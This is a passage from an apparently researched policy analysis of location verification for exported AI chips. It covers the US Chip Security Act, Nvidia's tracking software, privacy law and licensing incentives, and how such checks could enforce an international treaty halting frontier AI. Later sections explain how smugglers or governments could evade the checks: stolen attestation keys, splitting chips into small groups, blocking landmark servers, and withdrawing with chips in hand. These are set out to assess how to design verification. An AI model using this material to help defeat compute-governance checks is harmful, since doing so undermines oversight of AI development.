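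A mandate could create a new dispute over lawful sales to China. The June text applies to exports in general, so it would apparently cover an H200 licensed for sale in Shanghai. The Chinese regulator that objected to a rumoured tracker would probably also object to one required by US law. The Commerce Department could choose audits for those buyers instead, but Beijing would have to let the auditors in.

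### Whether answering a location query weakens a chip

A location check adds some security risk. The chip or its server must run extra code that exchanges messages with a machine outside the building, and a mistake in that code could give an attacker a way in. A mistake in firmware would be especially serious because firmware controls the hardware beneath the customer's own software. The results of the checks also add to the sensitive records that a chip registry would hold.

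The Clipper comparison overstates the danger, however. The government's Clipper keys could decrypt private messages, whereas a chip's attestation key only signs replies and can stay inside the chip. Someone who broke into a landmark server could learn roughly where the chips were and falsify the results, but could not read the models running on the chips or shut the chips down.

How much risk remains depends on the design. The table lists design choices that reduce it and what each would cost the agency doing the checking.

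| Design choice | Risk it lowers | Cost to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's machine opens every connection | Outsiders sending unwanted messages to the chip | Needs a deadline, so that an owner cannot simply never call |
| Published source code | Hidden functions and unnoticed mistakes | Cheats can study the code too |
| Code that cannot read customers' data or stop the chip | Spying or sabotage through the feature | None for a location check |
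| A stored pass or fail instead of a reply time | Theft of location records | Gradual changes in reply time go unnoticed |

The owner's server can open the connection once a day, as long as the landmark server still sends the random number and times the answer, because an owner who controlled the clock could cheat. This leaves the distance bound unchanged and lets the data centre's firewall refuse every connection that starts outside. Choosing the time of the check doesn't help a smuggler, who could not move 10,000 chips from Shenzhen to Johor every day.

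Nvidia has already adopted some of these ideas in its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The program that runs on the customer's server has public source code, and Nvidia says it only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. Customers can also save sample output locally to see what it collects. If part of a location check ran in the chip's firmware, that source code would need to be public too. The chipmaker could still ship something different, so independent engineers should be able to build the firmware from the published source and confirm that it matches the chip's signed measurements.

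Coarse records work better in some places than in others. For a chip in Johor, the landmark server in Singapore could record only whether the reply took less than 13 milliseconds, a time that rules out Hainan, and discard the exact figure. BIS would then hold one yes-or-no record per chip per day. Even chips that are really in Taiwan may have reply times consistent with being in China, so officials need to know the usual reply times to notice a change. Owners in Taiwan would have to reveal more or accept more inspections.

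### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) makes the fullest version of the market argument. Its senior vice president, Mike Flynn, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that ITI represents 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He had argued against the Chip Security Act three months earlier in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*.

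Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He objects to the government requiring it, because that would make American technology look like an arm of the US government. Some allies already want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned their agencies from using certain US products. Flynn calls their security worries unfounded but expects them to affect purchases. Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and a foreign government would have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private.

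He also warned that the version then before Congress could lead to checks on what customers were computing, which would be far more intrusive than a location check. The June text does not require such checks, but the department could still consider them in its later assessments. Congress could weaken Flynn's objection considerably by ruling them out.

Buyers can switch only if another company can supply them. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, was far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told it that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. Chinese factories also had trouble meeting demand at home. A rapid loss of foreign customers is therefore unlikely, but the gap may narrow over the years a mandate would be in force. China reportedly planned to triple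 its output of AI chips in 2026. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% in its Shanghai debut in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, a sign that investors also expect growth.

For most buyers in Southeast Asia, a location check would also add little to the existing requirements. They already need US licences, must answer questions about their own customers and may receive visits from Nvidia. A Malaysian operator that accepted all this would have little reason to abandon Nvidia over a daily exchange of random numbers. A defence ministry might well feel differently, but it would also have to ask what data a Chinese chip sent to its maker, and it would be relying on a promise that the chip was "tracking-free".

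Companies that track goods and verify locations predict that the Act would increase chip sales. Several, including GeoComply, backed it in a June 2026 letter, as NBC News reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expect better verification to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to more markets, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). This is plausible because officials who can check where chips are have less reason to refuse exports. But these companies sell the kind of service a mandate would require, so their forecasts deserve the same caution as the chipmakers'.

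At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that cutting ties with China would immediately hand it 40% to 60% of the world, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). This argument for selling chips to China has little bearing on whether a chip in Malaysia should respond to a location check, unless Beijing retaliated against Nvidia for complying.

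### From an opt-in tool to a condition of sale

Nvidia's conduct is a better guide to what buyers will tolerate than either side's predictions. In 2025, while its trade association was calling the technology untested, Nvidia privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location. Bill Foster says the company also told him privately that it could implement the Act's measures. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but his account matters less now that the company has made the software available.

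Nvidia announced its location-tracking software in December 2025 as an optional install for customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not use the software to switch off a smuggled chip, though the data might help the company work out how the chip was smuggled. The software became generally available in May 2026. The service is free, checks the integrity of supported chips daily or on demand, and produces inventory reports that customers can download.

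The release post presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle chips, and mentions location only as a way to group machines on a dashboard. If operators supply those locations themselves, a report could prove which chips they have but not where the chips are. The version Nvidia announced in December 2025 could estimate location from network delays. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said which method it will use in government audits. The department should settle the method before it accepts any Fleet Intelligence report as evidence that a chip is outside China.

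Since November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official Nvidia partners must enrol in its chip tracking, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia has also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers, and told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China.

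On 30 November, Nvidia went further and announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not specify when the requirement would start or which chip generations it would cover. Nvidia also promised to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide and, as CBS News reported, to support a law that would explicitly authorize the rules.

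Nvidia evidently thinks it can impose location checks on many of its customers without losing too many of them. This is an imperfect test, because neoclouds depend on scarce Nvidia chips more than most buyers do, and the company made the announcement the day before Huang began two rounds of testimony to Congress. But if many foreign neoclouds turn to Chinese chips in 2027, Flynn's warning will look much stronger, and the Commerce Department will know this before its first rule is due at the end of that year.

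### What a vendor can do and what needs a law

At the Senate hearing, Huang cited Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. He did not endorse the Act in these remarks, but they weaken the claim that chipmakers' existing efforts are enough.

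The Megaspeed case illustrates the problem with leaving checks to a supplier. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put the Singaporean company on a no-sale list after Nvidia met resistance to some inspections of shipments, The Korea Times reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he learned of the June 2025 decision only later, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Yet a few weeks before the hearing, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. A supplier can refuse further sales, but it can't make a customer allow an inspection, and its chief executive may not hear that the customer has refused. Under the Act, the Commerce Department could require blocked checks to be reported to BIS.

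Lawmakers who questioned Teter in private doubted that Nvidia's compliance work had kept up with the importance of its products. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia is now adding a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. The chief security officer and a new vice president for national security will report to Huang. Infobae cites Reuters' concern that this structure concentrates power in the chief executive, who is also responsible for sales.

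Nvidia's programme also covers only its direct customers. When Senator Dave McCormick asked who had been behind the company's rapid growth in Singapore, Huang answered that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do". Nvidia's contract with the first buyer gives it little control over later buyers, whereas US export rules apply to the chip through every resale. A legal mandate would also bind AMD and other American chipmakers. Without one, a buyer that disliked Nvidia's checks could choose another American supplier, and Nvidia would lose the sale. Nvidia could also drop the programme once Congress lost interest.

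But the law would be slower. The Act's first requirement would probably apply from late December 2027, while Nvidia can refuse an order immediately without proving anything in court. The mandate also would not cover chips already installed abroad until someone moved or sold them, whereas Nvidia can require their owner to enrol them before buying more. Engineers can improve the software every month, while a regulation takes much longer to change.

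A company that Nvidia wrongly drops from its list of approved buyers may never learn why and has no obvious way to appeal. The Act offers little judicial review, but the department would at least have to publish its rules and consult the public on them.

A good rule would use the vendor's tools without relying on its judgement. The Commerce Department could accept Fleet Intelligence, or AMD's equivalent, if the tool met published standards and sent failed checks to BIS as well as to the customer. The department may not need to wait for Congress. In a letter of 20 March 2026, the Act's lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to begin implementing some of the Act's provisions, according to Senator Cotton's office (2026). Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, when senators can ask him what came of the request. The Banking Committee has already authorised a subpoena in case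 he does not appear.

### Privacy and data laws in host countries

An operator abroad must obey local law as well as Nvidia's contract. TecnoAndroid notes that the new requirement raises practical questions for European cloud companies. How serious these questions are depends on what information leaves the data center.

Remote location checks are easier to reconcile with privacy law than the inspections and customer audits that cover what they miss. A chip's timed reply contains a random number, a signature and some firmware measurements. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects information about identifiable people, which would not normally include the serial number of a chip in a company's data centre. Inspections and audits involve much more personal data, because an inspection may record the names of staff and an audit of rented computing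 power examines who the customers are.

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. An operator would probably be safe in giving BIS a list of its own chips. Giving it records of how customers use those chips would be riskier, particularly if BIS asked for them through Nvidia without involving a European authority.

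Some countries require certain data, often government records, to stay within their borders. A location check does not need to send any of this data abroad. Fleet Intelligence, however, sends readings on chip use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, and a defence ministry might not want a foreign company to see when its computers were busy. A version that sent only the signed location reply would avoid most of this problem.

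Host governments could also run some of the landmark servers. Malaysia might operate one in Kuala Lumpur and give BIS only the identities of chips that failed the location check. BIS would still want a second server outside Malaysian control, for example in Singapore, because a single compromised server could clear chips that were really in China. Alerts from a host's own server could also help its prosecutors arrest people whom US authorities could reach only through extradition. Singapore has already charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to smuggled chips, and Taiwan has accused nine people of illegal exports.

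### Easier licences in return for verification

The United States can offer foreign buyers more chips, which is a stronger incentive than relief from suspicion. The Biden administration tried this in a rule published in January 2025. A company headquartered outside the countries of concern that met its security requirements could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to The FPS Review. In countries that were not close US allies, buyers without that status had to share a limit of 50,000 per country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

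The Commerce Department then made similar bargains one at a time. In November 2025 it approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals. The department would have had more leverage if it had settled the terms first.

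The licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours, in force since November 2026, makes this kind of offer more valuable. If the Malaysian operator wanted 5,000 more chips that it could rent out at $2 an hour each, every month spent waiting for a licence would cost it about $7.2 million in revenue. If BIS promised a quick decision to operators whose existing chips answered daily pings, the saving would far outweigh the trouble of installing the software. The operator would then ask for the checks itself, which penalties are unlikely to make it do.

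An operator deciding where to build a data centre needs terms that hold for years, so it would have to believe that the promise of a faster procedure would last. The January 2025 rule lasted only four months. Congress could help by writing the faster procedure into law, but under the June text the department would only make recommendations on loosening controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

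Easier licensing also has to depend on the quality of the check. If a yearly statement from the buyer earned the same benefits as daily pings, shell companies would choose the statement, and the policy would speed up their orders. BIS could let a new buyer start with 500 chips and double its order after each quarter of clean checks. A shell company would then have to run a real data centre for nine months before it could order 4,000. Honest new buyers would face the same wait, though BIS could shorten it for those that agreed to unannounced inspections.

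## Limiting chip supply to countries that have halted frontier AI

Under a halt agreement, only countries that agreed to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, beyond a set limit could buy advanced chips. That is a much larger commitment than answering daily location pings. Location checks designed to catch smugglers would then have to give rival governments convincing evidence that none of them was cheating.

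### Chips as the reward for joining

The fullest version of this idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for the United States and China to lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that members would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead in AI, and inspections could expose secrets. In November 2025 they saw no political will for such a treaty and offered it as a long-term goal.

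The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prevent anyone from repeating that run.

Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with an international technical body tracking each sale, and would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that equipment needs the stricter rule because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, build chip factories, leave and keep producing for many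 years. Non-members could still rent chips located in member countries, under monitoring, unless members decided to ban that too.

Refusing to sell chips could work because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the machines that print their finest features. A halt agreement would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation, although many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft proposes that Taiwan declare itself bound by the terms and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

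### What location checks would have to show

Members would have to prove to one another that their chips had not reached non-members and that the chips still in their own countries were at declared, monitored sites.

Showing that a chip has not reached a country outside the agreement is like showing that it is not in China, except that the forbidden area would depend on which countries had joined. If Malaysia joined and Singapore did not, a 2-millisecond reply from a chip in Johor to a landmark server in Singapore would not show that the chip was in Malaysia, because a chip in Singapore could reply just as quickly. If a country left the agreement, chips already there would be in forbidden territory.

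Showing that chips stay at declared sites requires much more precision. The draft would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cost about $500,000 and fit in two servers. Chips would count as a group if they share a site, have fast links or work together on a task. Each country would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared facilities and list their locations and serial numbers. It would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

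Moving a chip 50 km within Malaysia matters little for export control, but under the draft treaty the same move could take the chip from a monitored hall to a secret laboratory.

### When the chip holder is a government

Unlike a shell company, which has to hide from the authorities, a government can control the internet providers, the data centres and the inspectors' visas, and it may accept being caught if it expects to gain enough from cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. They suggest safeguards should make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

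The distance bound holds even against a government, because no signal can travel faster than light. But a government could block the landmark servers' queries or seize any servers on its territory. Servers abroad would be safe from seizure but often too far away to be useful. A chip 1,000 km from the nearest server would take at least 10 milliseconds to answer by fibre, and the strict bound would place it anywhere within 1,500 km of that server. So inspectors would need to guard a landmark server inside the declared data centre. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

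Attestation is the most vulnerable part. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably could not protect their secret keys from the most capable states, and that better chips would take at least two years to develop. If extracting one key took three days, one laboratory would need about 16 years to extract 2,000 keys, but 60 laboratories could do it in 100 days. A government could also order a chipmaker on its territory to hand over keys or to build in a hidden flaw.

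Physical inspection is the most reliable check because it need not rely on the chip's key. An inspector can disconnect a server, give it a demanding calculation and time the result. A government with stolen keys could make a cheap processor identify itself as a missing chip, but that processor could not calculate as fast as the real chip.

The main problem is getting inspectors into suspicious sites. The draft would require access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, let officials search vehicles leaving in the meantime, and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Routine monitoring of declared sites would not require a vote, so the veto would protect undeclared sites, where cheating would be most likely. A better rule would bar a country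 from voting on its own inspection, though the United States and China might both refuse to sign a treaty that contained it.

Return requests, which ask an owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby office, lose most of their value when a government is hiding the chips. If 2% of a country's chips were missing, a round of 149 requests would include about three of the missing ones. A smuggler would struggle to bring three chips back across two borders in 48 hours, but a government could send a plane. If the chips were at a secret site within the country, it could deliver them by van. Inspectors could still choose chips from the racks and take them away for testing, but they would need access to the building.

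People may be harder to control than machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

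The paper finds that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work are closest to ready because they need little new technology. It is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The paper is a working draft that had not gone through formal peer review.

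Refusing to cooperate can also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements allow others to presume a violation when a country obstructs inspectors, and that an AI agreement could make obstruction itself a violation. Under such an agreement, a government that cut off the landmark servers would be in violation even if every chip was still in place.

### Losing 2,000 chips out of 100,000

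If a member imported 100,000 H100s for its declared data centres and let 2% of them go to a non-member, those 2,000 chips would cost about $62 million at the price the draft assumes.

The 2,000 chips are 125 times the draft's monitoring threshold. The table shows how quickly different numbers of chips could reach the training limit, assuming, as the draft does, that chips run at half their top speed. The row for 2,000 chips is calculated the same way.

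| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Whether satellites would help to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Yes |
| 2,000 | 6 days | Only somewhat |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Only somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | No |
| 16 | 2 years | No |

The non-member could match DeepSeek-R1's training computation in a little over three weeks. It would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their models to the government. The leak would therefore let the non-member easily exceed the agreement's limit, but not match the largest developers.

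Finding the 2,000 chips afterwards would be difficult. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as many factories do. The non-member could also split them into 125 groups of 16, which would each fall outside the treaty's definition if kept apart. The best chance of detection is therefore at the site the chips left. The table compares daily timing checks with monthly visits in which inspectors test 149 randomly chosen servers, enough for a 95% chance of finding a 2% loss.

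| What the member's government does | Daily timing checks | Monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because a corrupt operator sold the chips | Almost certain to notice within a week | 95% chance at the next visit |
| Reports the chips as broken | Notice the silence but cannot test the excuse | Inspectors ask to see the broken chips |
| Answers with stolen keys from the declared site | Almost no chance | 95% chance at the next visit, if inspectors test computing speed |
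| Shuts out inspectors and landmark servers | Every chip falls silent at once | No count, but an obvious breach |

At the replacement rate measured at a US research centre, 0.45% a year, 100,000 chips would produce about 450 failures a year, so a government's claim of 2,000 extra failures in one year would be implausible. It could, however, spread the false claims over several years. The draft would close this gap by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

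Inspectors visiting monthly would discover the loss about two weeks after the chips left, on average. The non-member would probably need part of that time to ship and install them, but the training run would take only six days. Monthly inspections would therefore probably be enough to prove the violation but not to prevent it. Weekly visits would cut the average delay to three or four days, at four times the cost.

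The diplomatic procedure would take time too. A member accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain itself, and inspectors might wait another day for access after the Council voted. Another member could request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, but the inspection would only confirm that the chips were gone. Inspectors would have no right under the treaty to enter the country that had received them.

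The members could demand closer monitoring of the remaining 98,000 chips, make the offender give some of them up, or impose sanctions. They could also stop selling it new chips. If chips last about three years, the country would then lose roughly a third of its computing power each year. The draft would allow cyberattacks and seizures against the non-member and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave this threat implicit, as similar agreements often do, but think stating it openly makes deterrence more effective. The threat also means that a mistaken location check could contribute to a war, so nobody should use force based on only one kind of evidence.

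A supplier could reduce the danger by delivering chips in batches. If the member received 10,000 at a time and each batch had to pass inspection before the next one shipped, a 2% leak from one batch would be 200 chips. Those chips would need 58 days to reach the training limit, which leaves time for an inspection and a response.

### A member that leaves with its chips

A country could also follow every rule until it had all the chips it wanted and then leave. The draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to hand over its monitored chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government leaving to build frontier AI would have little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite sanctions.

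Location checks would give very little warning that a government was about to break the halt, because the chips would be at their declared sites until the last day. The government could then expel the inspectors and disconnect the landmark servers. Other members would know within a day, but 100,000 chips could pass the training limit in under 3 hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

Stopping this would require some control over the chips themselves. The draft's commentary suggests that new chips could need operating licences approved by several countries, which would stop renewing them after a withdrawal. The amount of computing a country could do before its chips stopped would depend on how long the licences lasted:

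| Licence length | Most that 100,000 H100s could do before it expired |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or over 250 times the training limit |
| 1 day | 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8.5 times the limit |
| 2 hours | 7 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit |

Two-hour licences would be impractical, since a brief failure at the licensing authority would stop data centres in every member country. One-day licences may be good enough, because a one-day breakout would allow only about twice the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, and Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The chips would still have to resist a government that tried to remove the licence check while no inspectors were present.

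The commentary also mentions mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A government planning to leave the agreement could disconnect its chips beforehand, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other would use its kill switch first.

Housing the chips in a third country looks more robust. The member could own the chips and use them remotely, and the host could seize them if the member withdrew. Location checks would work best here, because they would only have to show that the chips had not left the host country. But the member would have to trust the host not to seize the chips for other reasons, which a great power would find hard to accept.

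### What location checks cannot reach

Even perfect location checks would miss many of the chips that matter to a halt agreement. The largest gap is probably chips exported or smuggled before any mandate. Scher and colleagues guess that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China illegally by late 2025, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000. If China joined and declared 99% of 660,000 chips, the remaining 6,600 could reach the training limit in under two days. Because owners could refuse a firmware update, the draft treats firmware tracking only as a supplement and relies on sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections.

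Location verification would also miss chips that non-members make for themselves. China already has a small chip supply chain, and its chips do not carry Nvidia's keys. If China joined, inspectors could monitor its factories and register chips as they left the production line. This is easier than searching for finished chips because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories in the world make the most advanced ones. If China stayed out, other countries could refuse to sell it chipmaking machinery but could not make China's chips respond to a landmark server.

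The Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based. This makes sense for a law about exports, but other countries would be unlikely to halt their own work based on checks that excluded American data centres. The draft would apply the same rules to American companies, with Chinese inspectors on site. Congress accepted a similar arrangement in 1998, when it passed a law that made US companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes international inspections.

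Chips can also do forbidden work at an approved site. A data centre in Johor could pass every location check while training a model far over the limit. Detecting this requires checking what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising, because chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions send out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups, then check the cables. The operator could also keep a log of its chips' work and let a trusted facility rerun a sample of that work.

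These methods become less effective as the forbidden activity gets smaller. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so the 2,000 missing chips would be near the bottom of their range and a group of 16 far below it. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has also fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, two chips could do work that the treaty had assumed would need 16. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Critics could reasonably see this as its most intrusive demand, and location checks would not help enforce it.

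### Whose clocks and whose keys

For export control, the United States can run the landmark servers and rely on Nvidia's certificates, but China would have no reason to accept the results in a treaty. If the United States controlled Nvidia's signing key, it could fake the presence of chips at its declared sites and run the real ones elsewhere. China could do the same with Huawei's keys.

The landmark servers are the easier part to share, because each government has to trust only its own. The United States and China could each place a server in every declared data centre and separately check that the same chip replies quickly. Each would want its own guards or seals on its server, and the host would want assurance that the server was not spying on the data centre.

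Keys are harder because a chip usually has one maker. Inspectors from both sides could watch the factory load the keys and then jointly sign each chip's certificate, so that neither government could later add a chip that does not exist. That would not rule out a hidden design flaw that revealed the keys to one side. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an unsolved problem. They also propose separate devices that both sides have examined and approved. The two sides could produce these in large batches, and each side could take some apart at random and install others. Any action against the chips, such as withholding a licence, could require several parties to agree.

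The draft would leave most of the judgement to the United States and China. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would run its own verification through its own intelligence agencies. This might reassure those two governments, but smaller members would have to trust one or both of them. Smaller members would also be giving two nuclear powers a list of their data centres' locations, in a treaty that allows strikes on data centres. The draft's commentary lists easier disabling as an advantage of consolidating chips. A small country might reasonably want a third government, or the technical body itself, to hold some of the keys before it signed.

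### Whether export enforcement prepares the way

Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls lets governments test methods that could later support international agreements. Within a few years, governments might learn from the Chip Security Act how often compliant sites fail timing checks, what inspections cost, and whether anyone can keep a chip registry accurate. They could not learn these things quickly in a crisis. Chips that disappear now would also be hard to recover later, so better enforcement would leave fewer hidden chips for a treaty to account for.

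Supporters of a halt seem to agree. Scher and colleagues list forming a US government group on location verification among the steps that could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls also help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join for an agreement to work.

The trial would leave out the hardest parts, however. Catching a Malaysian shell company with landmark servers would not show whether timing checks could withstand 60 laboratories extracting keys. No foreign inspector would enter an American data centre, and nobody would check what a chip was computing. Success against smugglers could even lead governments to trust timing checks too much in a treaty.

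Unilateral tracking could also make agreement harder. China summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking less than three months after the first bill. If the Commerce Department spent years using location checks to keep chips out of China, Beijing might see any similar check in a treaty as an American weapon, and Chinese engineers would have had years to study the weaknesses of such checks. Tracking would also give China another reason to build its own chips, which would be outside the American system. The American exemption would make verification look like something the United States does to other countries.

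This argument is plausible but rests mostly on one episode, and Beijing had reasons to make its own chips long before anyone proposed tracking. The effect probably depends on what Washington offers in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace blanket bans, which would let American companies sell more. China might view checks differently if they let it buy chips instead of only blocking sales. Washington would need to be very confident in the checks before making that offer, and existing tools are not yet reliable enough against a government to justify that confidence.

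The Commerce Department could keep the option open at little cost. It could publish the format of the timed exchange, so that other governments could run their own landmark servers, and keep the location check separate from any means of turning a chip off. It could also volunteer a few American data centres for the same checks. The Act would not require this, but it could show foreign governments what they might one day have to accept at home.
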